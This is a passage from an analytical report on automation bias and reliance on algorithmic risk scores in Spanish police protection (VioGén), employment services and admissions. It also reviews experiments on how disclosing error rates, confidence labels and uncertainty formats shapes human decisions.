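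Even a specific reason to doubt a tool can mislead. Snow gave practitioners an example in which a tool rated a boy as low-risk, but an almost identical case the week before had turned out to involve abuse. Several said they would treat the boy's case more cautiously, and some admitted that worry would influence them. Snow regards this as recall bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a memorable case. The caution could also be sensible, since a recent failure on a similar case is some evidence that the tool is wrong about this one. How much caution is justified depends on how many similar cases the tool got right, which the practitioners could not know.

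Outcomes are a better test of workers' judgement than the quality of the explanations. In Allegheny, workers departed from scores that were too low much more often than from correct ones, and investigations largely supported their decisions, which is a sign of appropriate reliance. They did less well with scores that were too high, which suggests that the same workers could judge one kind of error well and not the other. The Colorado trial also points to good judgement, because fewer children were injured even though its teams did not follow the scores more closely. In Douglas County, nobody linked the transcripts to what later happened to the children, so it is unclear whether the scepticism there was justified.

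An agency could ask workers to record why they disagree with a high score before they screen out a report. It could then compare later injuries among children whose workers cited a specific fact with injuries among children whose workers cited only a general weakness of the model. If the first group were injured at least as often as the second, the workers' reasons would deserve less confidence, even if they described the model well. Child protection is better suited to this test than most services because many screened-out families receive no help from the agency, and their hospital records show what happened without it.

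## Evidence from police protection, employment services and admissions

Spanish police use an algorithmic estimate to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by her partner or former partner. The system, VioGén, dates from 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), an officer goes through an online form with the woman and marks each item, such as the use of a weapon or signs of jealousy, as present or absent. A formula weights the answers and returns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Police response ranges from checking on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels to measures at the highest that may include guarding her house or tracking the attacker's movements.

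### Where the 95% comes from

Officers can raise the level by hand, but they keep the system's result in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch takes this figure from a 2014 study it does not name. Among later accounts, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* gives no source, and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits Eticas. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, attributes the figure to officials.

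If all of these go back to the 2014 study, the figure predates the form that police adopted in March 2019. That form added a separate calculation of homicide risk, which can automatically raise a case's risk level. The number of extreme-risk cases then rose and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled, so officers may now have fewer reasons to raise a level themselves.

An agreement rate cannot prove automation bias by itself, and VioGén's design makes the 95% even harder to interpret. The officer who accepts the risk level also filled in the form that produced it, so the level already reflects some of the officer's own judgement. An officer who senses danger may mark doubtful items as present, get a high level and have no reason to override it.

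AlgorithmWatch and Eticas also mention only increases. If officers cannot lower a level, every level they consider too high counts as agreement. Suppose officers think 5% of levels are too low and another 5% are too high. They raise the first group and have to accept the second, so the records show 95% agreement although the officers disagreed with the system in 10% of cases.

Officers may also keep a low level they doubt because resources are scarce and a higher level commits the police to more work. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. According to a police union, a single officer in some places works with more than 100 victims.

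Cases in which someone saw signs of danger but followed a low rating anyway would be better evidence of automation bias. In 2016 a woman near Seville reported that her husband had punched and choked her. Police interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated the risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. The rating clearly influenced the judge, who could have decided otherwise. But journalists investigated the case because she died, so it doesn't show how often officers and judges wrongly trust a low rating.

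In other cases, the police lacked the information that would have contradicted the rating. One woman told the New York Times that she repeatedly received a low rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell officers everything, some of whom she knew personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. Accepting a low rating based on incomplete answers is over-reliance, but not necessarily automation bias.

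### The homicide figures and the official defence

By the time of the New York Times investigation, 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. The Interior Ministry would not disclose their risk levels, so the newspaper used reports from a judicial agency, which gave the levels of 98 women who were later killed. Of these, 55 had a negligible or low rating. Sanz Gallardo, citing the Human Rights Research Center, gives the figure as 55 of 247, but the 55 were counted among the 98 women in the agency's reports.

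The correct share of killed women who were rated at the low end of the scale is 56%. About 83% of women with active cases had such ratings, so if the ratings had carried no information about homicide, roughly 83% of the women killed should have had them too. On these figures, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with low ones. This is a rough estimate, because the 83% describes active cases at one moment and the deaths cover more than a decade. Police protection may also have prevented some deaths among women with higher ratings. A rating can still be informative when most of the deaths are in the low group, because that group is so large.

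The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, or involved a different partner. It also says that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, because about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were later killed. Supporters argue that VioGén makes police judgement less subjective. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on the system, says it provides impartial information that could alert a young, inexperienced officer to danger late at night.

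That argument is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with unaided officers. The ministry instead cites a fall in repeat attacks from 40% to about 15% of cases. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the ratings from other changes in policing and the law. The government has also refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

In 2025 the ministry introduced a reformed system, VioGén 2. According to Sanz Gallardo, it abolishes the "no risk" level, requires officers to collect qualitative information about the woman's circumstances, and adds personalised protection plans. Abolishing the lowest level could affect many women, since Eticas found that 45% of cases received it. Sanz Gallardo reports no results from the reform, but it could increase protection even if officers still accept 95% of ratings, because it changes what happens when they leave a rating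 unchanged.

### A recommendation that caseworkers ignored

Employment services provide better evidence of influence because researchers have randomised which caseworkers see an estimate. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, report a trial in 21 Swiss employment offices between May and December 2005. The system predicted how many months of stable work a job seeker would have over the next year if they joined each type of programme, or none for now. It therefore estimated benefit, whereas most profiling tools estimate only risk. It also showed caseworkers how precise the predictions were by sorting the programmes into those that were significantly best, intermediate and worst.

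The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and left 137 without it. Caseworkers with access received an hour's introduction and a suggestion to choose from the best group, but the decision remained entirely theirs. The system made predictions for 18,713 of their job seekers. The researchers also calculated predictions for the 16,677 job seekers in the control group but kept those predictions hidden.

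These hidden predictions show how often caseworkers would have agreed with the system by chance or through their own judgement. Caseworkers chose the top recommendation for 12% of job seekers and something from the best group for 29%, whether or not they had access to the predictions. The recommendations therefore seem to have had no influence on the decisions that agreed with them.

Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of the job seekers in the treated group. This explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. If opening a prediction had raised the chance of a match by ten percentage points, the match rate for the whole treated group would have risen by almost four points.

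Behncke and colleagues conclude that caseworkers either ignored the system or were overconfident in their own experience. Caseworkers may also have had goals other than the employment outcome the system used. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim was to improve the client's personal situation, and only 25% named a rapid return to work, which the law emphasises. A caseworker with the first aim could reasonably reject a recommendation based on months of employment. The trial did not test these explanations.

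Fear of losing control can also stop a system before anyone tests it. In the 1990s Canada developed a similar support system that left decisions to staff. Behncke and colleagues report that the government never introduced it, mainly because of data security concerns and resistance from caseworkers who saw it as a threat to their jobs.

### A forecast that redirected effort

Caseworkers did respond to a software forecast in a later trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, though not as the employment service intended. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded details such as the job seeker's motivation and forecast how long the person would be unemployed. The software then made a forecast and showed it for a randomly chosen half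 of the cases.

AEA RCT Registry's *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026) adds that the screen showed the two forecasts together, with the software's also on a "job chances barometer". The service expected caseworkers to see when they had been too optimistic and give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers' forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 82 days, but the software's were also too optimistic, by 65 days.

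The model explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own forecasts. A sensible caseworker who knew this would have given the model little weight. In the 1,174 cases with a second forecast about three months later, seeing the model's prediction had changed caseworkers' beliefs only modestly, mainly when it predicted a short period of unemployment. By then, caseworkers had learned a good deal from the job search, which could have hidden an earlier effect.

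Caseworkers' behaviour changed more clearly. When the model predicted 90 days or less of unemployment, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. They did not noticeably change their use of sanctions or programmes, or the number of job applications they required. People with short predictions then left unemployment faster, with no sign of lower earnings or more frequent returns to unemployment. Little changed for the people the service had wanted to help.

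In the control group, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work soon, which suggests that they do not simply prefer easy cases. Arni and Körtner therefore propose that the prediction gave supervisors a standard for judging caseworkers. If someone predicted to be unemployed for 80 days is still unemployed after 150, the caseworker can less easily blame the delay on a difficult case.

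Their model expresses this as the minimum effort that avoids blame:

e = 1 − κp ÷ b

Here *p* is the predicted duration, *b* is the duration the caseworker expects without extra effort, and *e* is the proportion by which effort must shorten *b*. κ is the supervisor's tolerance, which equals 1 if supervisors expect the case to end by the predicted date. Suppose the caseworker expects 100 days. A prediction of 120 days requires no extra effort, a prediction of 80 requires a 20% cut, and a prediction of 20 requires an 80% cut, which may seem hopeless. The model therefore implies that effort rises most when a short prediction still looks achievable. Consistent with this, the increase in meetings was concentrated where the caseworker also expected a short spell.

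This differs from bail decisions, where a judge can avoid blame by following a recommendation. A Fribourg caseworker had no recommendation to follow and could be blamed for a bad outcome after a good forecast. However, the trial did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so it did not test this mechanism directly. The researchers also registered the trial only in 2026, long after it ended. The result concerns one subgroup and one of four measures of caseworkers' behaviour, so a replication with a plan fixed in advance would be valuable.

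### Overrides in Sweden and private information in Flanders

Neither Swiss trial shows whether practitioners who depart from an estimate make better decisions. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined this question using 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's employment service in 2022. An algorithm used 26 variables to predict whether a person would find work within six months. Caseworkers saw its recommendation, either that the person should search for work independently or that they needed a programme, but not its score.

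Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations overall, but the rate was 9.3% for recommendations of independent search and 53.7% for recommendations of a programme. The records did not state every assignment, so Rambjer inferred some of them from whether the person started a programme within three months. A caseworker who followed a recommendation for a programme could therefore be counted as overriding it if the person started late.

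To judge the overrides, Rambjer needed to know how people recommended for a programme would have fared without one. Job seekers chose an appointment time without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so different caseworkers saw similar groups. Some caseworkers left 71% of their job seekers to search alone and others left 97%. Among people above a given score, Rambjer compared the employment rates of those left to search alone across these caseworkers, then extended the trend to a hypothetical caseworker who left everyone to search alone. The result estimates how everyone above that score would have done without a programme, assuming the trend continues beyond the caseworkers in the data.

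The algorithm was better than caseworkers at reserving programmes for people who would struggle without them. With the same share of people assigned to programmes, the people caseworkers left to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than the people the algorithm would have left to do so. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than random assignment would have.

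Overrides did not increase total employment either. Compared with following every recommendation, the average override rate was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in full-time employment after six months. After twelve months, the estimated fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

Caseworkers' reasons for rejecting one type of programme, job search assistance, varied greatly in value. The most common was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job. These people's employment rate was 23.5 percentage points above the estimated average if all job seekers had searched alone. The rate was 6.8 points above that average when the caseworker cited good prospects, but 32 points below it when the person had declined to take part. Caseworkers who gave the first reason were using facts that the model lacked, while those who gave the last were mainly respecting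 the person's preference. An agency that counted all of these overrides together would learn little about its caseworkers' judgement.

Overrides also changed who received help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer thought their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by placing 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden in programmes. But employment fell among people born in Sweden and did not change among immigrants.

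*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared people in Flanders, Belgium, who were selected for counselling by an algorithm, were selected by counsellors or selected themselves. Counsellors appeared to have valuable information about job prospects that the risk score did not capture. The employment service used the algorithm to assign only a small fraction of the people studied. The Swedish results suggest that an agency with well-informed staff can still lose by giving them full discretion, because they may use their information for other aims or override the model in many cases where they have no extra information.

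### Two scores for the same applicant

University admissions provide a clearer test of whether the score officers see changes their decisions. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random, for each of 19,545 applications. One model was trained on a single earlier admissions cycle and the other on two. When tested on past applications, the first ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 86.9% of the time, and the second did so 87.8% of the time.

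The two models were similarly accurate but placed 73.2% of applicants in different deciles, or tenths of the ranking. Showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could easily be zero. The results for larger disagreements followed no consistent pattern. Showing the second model's score appeared to raise admissions by 3.7 points when it was four deciles higher, but to lower them by 4.7 points when it was five deciles higher. These results are probably due to chance in small groups.

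The main estimate is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, but admission was also rare. Among applicants with two different scores, only about 4% were admitted when officers saw the lower one. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, and also with a higher score raising an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment provides stronger evidence against heavy dependence on the score than against a smaller influence.

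Applicants with higher scores were still much more likely to be admitted. Officers apparently valued many of the same strengths that raised the models' scores, much as Swiss caseworkers sometimes chose a recommended programme without seeing the recommendation. The experiment also compared one score with another and did not test the effect of having no score. The university used scores to help officers decide which applications to read first, and a score could affect when an application was read or how much attention it received without changing the final decision.

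### Why deference differs between settings

It is tempting to rank these agencies from the most to the least deferential, but the studies measured different things.

| Setting | Role of the estimate | Agreement with it | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish police | Sets the protection level unless an officer raises it | About 95% | Unknown |
| Swiss offices, 2005 | Optional advice on a website | 29% chose from the best group | None detected |
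| Fribourg | Forecast beside the caseworker's own | No recommendation to follow | More early meetings after short forecasts |
| Swedish offices | Recommended category of support | 86.5% | Unknown |
| University admissions | Score beside the application | No recommendation to follow | Little or none from a higher score |

The Spanish and Swedish figures might be much lower if researchers could subtract the decisions that staff would have made anyway. The three randomised experiments avoid this problem, but each tested an estimate within a single setting, so none tested why practitioners defer more in some settings than in others.

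Defaults are a plausible explanation for the high agreement in Spain, where an officer has to act to change the risk level and the protection measures that come with it. The best evidence that defaults matter still comes from the recommendation that Kentucky added to its bail scores. Some American employment services refer people to services automatically, in order of risk, until the places run out. Behncke and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation in Kentucky in which this shortened benefit claims by 2.2 weeks. That is evidence for a binding rule, under which staff make no decision and so cannot defer to the score.

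In the Swedish data, the same caseworkers, using the same software, followed 91% of recommendations for independent search but only 46% of those for a programme. This was despite the agency strongly advising them to follow recommendations for job search assistance and requiring a reason when they did not. A general habit of deference cannot explain the difference. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules either, because many job seekers recommended for a programme already had work lined up, and others were ineligible or unwilling.

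Letting officers raise levels but not lower them will increase the agreement rate whenever they think some levels are too high. It might also lead officers to stop noticing signs that a level is too high, since they can't lower it. This is conjecture, though, and one-sided correction also occurs without such a rule, as it did among Allegheny County's screeners.

Workload does not have a consistent effect across these settings. Spanish officers were overloaded and tended to accept the level, while some Swiss caseworkers had about 150 clients and rarely opened the predictions. Admissions officers were also under pressure, because applications had risen. Perhaps busy people take whichever option requires less effort, which in Spain was accepting the level and in the 2005 Swiss trial was not logging in to the website. None of these field experiments varied workload, and the laboratory studies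 of time pressure tested people who had already been shown the estimate.

Practitioners may also defer less when they know more than the model. Admissions officers could read recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that neither model used, and Swiss caseworkers met their clients in person. In Spain, much of what the officer learns goes into the form, so the officer has less additional information with which to challenge the result. None of the studies randomised how much practitioners knew. The Fribourg results don't fit this explanation neatly, because caseworkers there made better forecasts than the model but still changed whom they met after seeing the model's forecasts.

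## Telling users the error rate and the margin of error

An agency can give its staff a general error rate, such as "the model is wrong in one case out of five", or attach a margin of error, a probability or a confidence level to each estimate. A general rate helps caseworkers decide how much to rely on the model overall, but it doesn't identify the cases they should doubt, which they need to know to catch the model's mistakes.

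### What a general error rate can change

Suppose the housing office's model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 of them are right. The caseworkers can't tell which 20 are wrong, and they follow 90 recommendations, chosen more or less at random. After the office announces the 20% error rate, they become warier and follow only 70. The table shows the average result.

| | Before the announcement | After it |
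|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 90 | 70 |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 30% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 62 |

The announcement cuts over-reliance by 20 percentage points but raises under-reliance by the same amount. Decisions get worse because most of the recommendations are right. In signal detection terms, the caseworkers override more readily (a lower criterion) but still cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones (d′ remains zero), so they would have done best to follow all 100.

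A general error rate becomes useful if caseworkers have another way to spot errors. Suppose interviews give them a reason for doubt in 15 of the 20 wrong cases and in 8 of the 80 right ones. If they had been following every recommendation anyway, learning the error rate might persuade them to act on these doubts. They would then correct 15 errors and introduce 8, raising the number of right decisions from 80 to 87. If the model were right 95% of the time, acting on equally reliable doubts would be a mistake, because caseworkers would correct about four errors and introduce nine or ten. Caseworkers can therefore use the error rate to judge how strong their evidence must be before they override a recommendation.

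The case for disclosure is simpler when a model performs worse than its users, because they should follow it less even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

### Accuracy rates in a lie-detection game

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of disclosing an AI adviser's accuracy, using advisers of different quality. They recruited 545 Americans through the online platform Prolific to read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed which contestant was honest in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI system's guess for each one and could keep their own answer or switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. They told about half of the participants how accurate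 their adviser was.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: accuracy hidden | Switched: accuracy disclosed | Final answers right: accuracy hidden | Final answers right: accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Disclosure reduced switching to the two weaker advisers and made no clear difference with the best one. This fits participants' expectations. On average, they thought the AI would be right on 60% of transcripts, so they learned nothing new when the best adviser's rate was disclosed as 60%.

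The researchers conclude that disclosure protects people from bad advisers, because participants' accuracy fell five percentage points with the 20% adviser when the rate was hidden and did not fall when they knew it. However, the two groups ended with almost the same accuracy. The uninformed group had further to fall because it started at about 31%, against 25% for the informed group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 40% adviser is better evidence for disclosure, because informed participants ended six points more accurate than uninformed ones.

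Final accuracy combines good switches with bad ones, so these figures do not separate over-reliance from under-reliance. When four in five of the AI's guesses are wrong, most of the switches that disclosure prevented were probably to wrong answers. With the 60% adviser, participants relied on the AI too little. They were right only about 37% of the time on their own, so they should have accepted every guess, but knowing the AI's accuracy did not persuade them to. They thought their own guesses had about a 60% chance of being right, so the AI seemed no better. Few caseworkers have the realistic idea of their own success rate that they would need to make sense of being told a model is right 60% of the time.

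The participants also received an unusually good disclosure, because the error rate they were given was for the same guesses they saw on their screens. An agency can only give the error rate from past cases, and that rate may no longer hold.

### When a high rate invites more trust

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Explicit accuracy information made participants use advice from all three sources more, and they used the more accurate sources most. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Earlier experiments on stated accuracy include one by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) on how a model's accuracy affects trust in it, and one by Liang and colleagues (2022) on how accuracy comparisons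 promote the use of a decision aid.

It is sensible to rely more on an accurate model, but an agency that publishes a high accuracy rate should expect its staff to follow more of the model's mistakes as well as more of its correct estimates. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often staff would have caught those mistakes.

An agency can also choose the wrong rate to publish. Staff who hear that the model in the earlier caseload example is 89% accurate may treat its flags as near-proof, although only 27% of the flags are correct. The agency could instead publish one rate for flagged cases and another for the rest. These rates still describe groups of cases, but they separate two kinds of output that need different treatment.

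### Margins near a cut-off

Disclosing uncertainty case by case can show staff where to concentrate their doubts. It can do this even when the margin is the same for every case. In the invented office, each household's true need lies within about 16 points of its score with 95% probability, and the cut-off is 70. The chance that a household's true need is above the cut-off depends on how far away its score is:

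| Score | Chance that true need is above 70 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 11% |
| 68 | 40% |
| 72 | 60% |
| 82 | 93% |

A caseworker with time for two follow-up calls should usually make them about the households that scored 68 and 72, because the other two recommendations are much less likely to be wrong. Focusing extra scrutiny on the recommendations most likely to be wrong can reduce over-reliance without an equal rise in under-reliance.

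Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied a decision of this kind. Psychology students managed a road maintenance company with a limited budget through 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting saves money in the long run when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. The students earned a little real money if they managed the budget well. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiments in detail.

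In the first experiment, all 304 students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw the probability of freezing, for example a "20% chance the temperature will be 32°F or less". A third saw this probability as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this one. The fourth received advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule. The table covers the 150 students in the main analysis. The first column shows how much worse their choices were, on average, than the best possible policy, and the other two cover nights near the 17% threshold.

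| Forecast | Expected loss per night | Salted when not worthwhile | Failed to salt when worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| With probability | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| With frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Students who saw a probability or frequency did better than those who saw only the temperature, and they also trusted the forecasts more. Across all nights, they salted 77% of the time when it was worthwhile and 16% when it was not, compared with 70% and 26% for the other two groups combined. Their d′ was therefore about 1.7, against 1.2 for the others, which means they were better at telling dangerous nights from safe ones. A general error rate alone cannot produce this improvement.

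The percentage added little information, because on nights with more accurate forecasts the temperature alone almost determined the chance of freezing (a correlation of −0.91). It probably helped by putting the forecast in terms of the decision. A student who sees "35°F" has to guess how often such nights end in frost, much as a caseworker who sees "72, plus or minus 16" has to guess what the range implies about the cut-off.

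Near the threshold, however, students who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted on 65% of the nights when salting was worthwhile, more than any other group. A 20% chance apparently seemed too small to justify salting, although the penalty was six times the cost of the salt. Students in this group who reported using a probability cut-off put it at about 31% on average. A police force that told officers a woman had a 20% chance of suffering a serious attack could have the same problem, because even an accurate percentage may reassure officers who should act.

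Uncertainty information helped most when forecasts were poor. The researchers doubled the typical forecast error for half of the nights, which made freezing more likely for the same predicted temperature. On nights when salting was right under both kinds of forecast, students given a probability or frequency raised their salting from 64% to 72% when the forecasts got worse. The others cut theirs from 63% to 58%, perhaps because they had stopped believing the forecasts. But this result, like the main ones, comes from students who began with the better forecasts. Among those who began with the poor ones, uncertainty information made no significant difference to decision quality, even after the forecasts improved. If an office launches a weak model, reporting accurate margins of error may not restore its caseworkers' confidence.

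The advice did not significantly improve on the temperature forecast, although following it would have been the best policy. In a second experiment, with 169 students, explaining the calculation behind the advice improved neither trust nor the expected value of decisions. A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with a probability or frequency, and both combinations beat the temperature alone. LeClerc considers combining them the best format. However, that experiment had no group that saw a probability without advice. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), an earlier conference summary of the research, reports that the combination did no better than uncertainty information alone.

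The students learned the actual temperature after every decision, feedback that caseworkers seldom get. The researchers had also made sure that the probabilities were reliable. The students knew nothing about the roads beyond what the forecast told them, so the experiments show how people use a stated probability but not how they combine it with information of their own.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

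An inaccurate confidence level can lead people to trust a system in the wrong cases. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 volunteers to solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle, the volunteers saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, moderate or low confidence. The researchers had scripted the suggestions to be right half the time. In eight puzzles, the stated confidence was high when the suggestion was right and low when it was wrong. In seven it was the reverse, and in the other five it was moderate.

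The suggestions raised volunteers' accuracy by 20 percentage points when confidence matched correctness, but by only 2 points when confidence was higher for wrong suggestions than for right ones. The next table shows the effects separately for wrong and right advice. Each index compares how often volunteers made the mistake with how often they avoided it, so 1 means both were equally common.

| AI's stated confidence | Dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Kept a wrong answer despite the AI's right one |
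|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High-confidence labels made volunteers more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Low-confidence labels protected them from the AI's mistakes but also led them to reject most of its correct suggestions. The labels therefore worked much like a general accuracy rate that changed from puzzle to puzzle. They raised or lowered reliance, which helped only when the label was high for correct advice or low for wrong advice.

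Fregosi and colleagues overstate what they tested when they present the result as a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong one time in ten when it reports 90% confidence, and they would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. All the volunteers used the same system, and its confidence labels predicted whether it was right only slightly better than chance. Each puzzle also appeared with only one label, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the pattern. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence of how much they would gain from a well-calibrated system.

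The volunteers rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). An agency that chose between two systems by asking staff which they preferred might favour the one that overstated its confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI system seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. Such exaggeration can help people who would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But an agency would first have to know that its staff under-rely on the model, and exaggeration would worsen the decisions of anyone who already follows it too readily. It would also make the stated probabilities useless for judging how much evidence staff need to override the model.

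*Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people's distrust of an AI lie detector grew with its confidence that someone was lying, and that this distrust undermined the system's accuracy. The study attributes the reaction to a reluctance to accuse people. A caseworker might be similarly reluctant to follow a confident recommendation to refuse a family help, and would then resist the model most when it was most likely to be right.

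### Uncertain cases and what users can add

Accurate confidence information can help a caseworker choose which recommendations to check, but it does not supply the missing facts. Suppose the office's model marks 20 of its 100 recommendations as uncertain, and that 12 of those 20 are correct, along with 68 of the other 80. The caseworkers follow the 80 and decide the 20 for themselves. If they decide 15 of the 20 correctly, the office makes 83 correct decisions, three more than the model would alone. If they decide 12 correctly, the total is the same as the model's. If they decide only 10 correctly, it falls to 78, even though they used the disclosure as intended.

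Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) found a pattern consistent with this in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. They asked 201 people from Prolific to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with an AI system's ranked list of possible labels. About half of the participants also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label.

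| | Unaided | AI's list | List with probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| All photographs | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |

The probabilities raised accuracy significantly, from 52% to 57%, but participants would still have done slightly better by always accepting the AI's first choice. They roughly matched the AI on animals but fell five points short of it on plants, which few of them knew well. The photographs also differed between the two categories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. Subramanian and colleagues cite a similar finding from an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which uncertainty information helped people decide when to trust a model but improved accuracy only if they knew enough to complement it.

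Knowing why a model is uncertain might help a caseworker judge whether they have anything to add. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using AI estimates of house prices. The first described the AI's uncertainty as either epistemic (caused by gaps in its knowledge) or aleatoric (caused by variation in prices). The second showed the amounts of both kinds side by side. The paper also examines how people's prior beliefs about a price affect their response, since someone with a firm belief may use a wide range as a reason to keep it.

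An agency would need to word such labels so that they do not discourage caseworkers from using facts the model lacks, such as the family's Friday deadline. "Not explained by the records" would be more accurate and more useful than "chance".

### Intervals, percentages and words

The same uncertainty can look quite different depending on the format. For a household that scores 72, the invented office could choose any of these:

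| Format | What the caseworker sees | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Need is probably between 56 and 88 | The caseworker must work out what the range means for the cut-off |
| Probability | A 60% chance that need is above the cut-off | A small percentage can seem negligible even when a mistake would be very costly |
| Frequency | Of 100 households like this, 60 are above the cut-off | It is unclear which households count as similar |
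| Words | The system is slightly confident | People may attach different probabilities to the same words |

Caseworkers can easily misread intervals when comparing two households. Suppose one household scores 84, with a 95% interval of 68 to 100, and another scores 60, with an interval of 44 to 76. Because the intervals overlap, a caseworker might conclude that the scores don't show which household is needier. But if the errors are independent, there is about a 98% probability that the household scoring 84 is needier, because reversing the order would take an unlikely combination of errors in opposite directions. An office that wants staff to compare households should give them the probability that one is needier than the other.

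Even experts have misinterpreted numerical and visual displays of uncertainty, according to research cited in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). A clearer display may help. The paper also describes a house-valuation study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which a plot made of dots, each representing an equal share of the possible outcomes, led people to slow down and think more analytically.

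Giving people a probability or a frequency seems to matter more than which of the two they get. In the road-salting experiment, the overall quality of decisions did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two formats. Psychologists have often found frequencies easier to understand, but LeClerc suggests that people already think of weather forecasts as statements about many similar days. Caseworkers may not think of families that way, so the result might not apply to them.

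*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that numerical estimates of uncertainty help people tell when precautions are necessary, and that the benefit does not depend on higher education. Joslyn adds that the format has to suit the decision. For the housing office, this is a reason to give the chance of being above the cut-off rather than the range around the score.

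Words are less precise than numbers, but many people find them more natural. Fregosi and colleagues chose words partly because earlier studies disagreed about numbers, with one treating 75% as high confidence and another as medium. The exact wording also matters. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some of its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", and others with impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but…".

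The first-person phrase expressing uncertainty made participants agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because participants followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some. The impersonal phrase had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A caseworker's screen that displays "the estimate is uncertain" may therefore reduce overreliance less than its designers expect.

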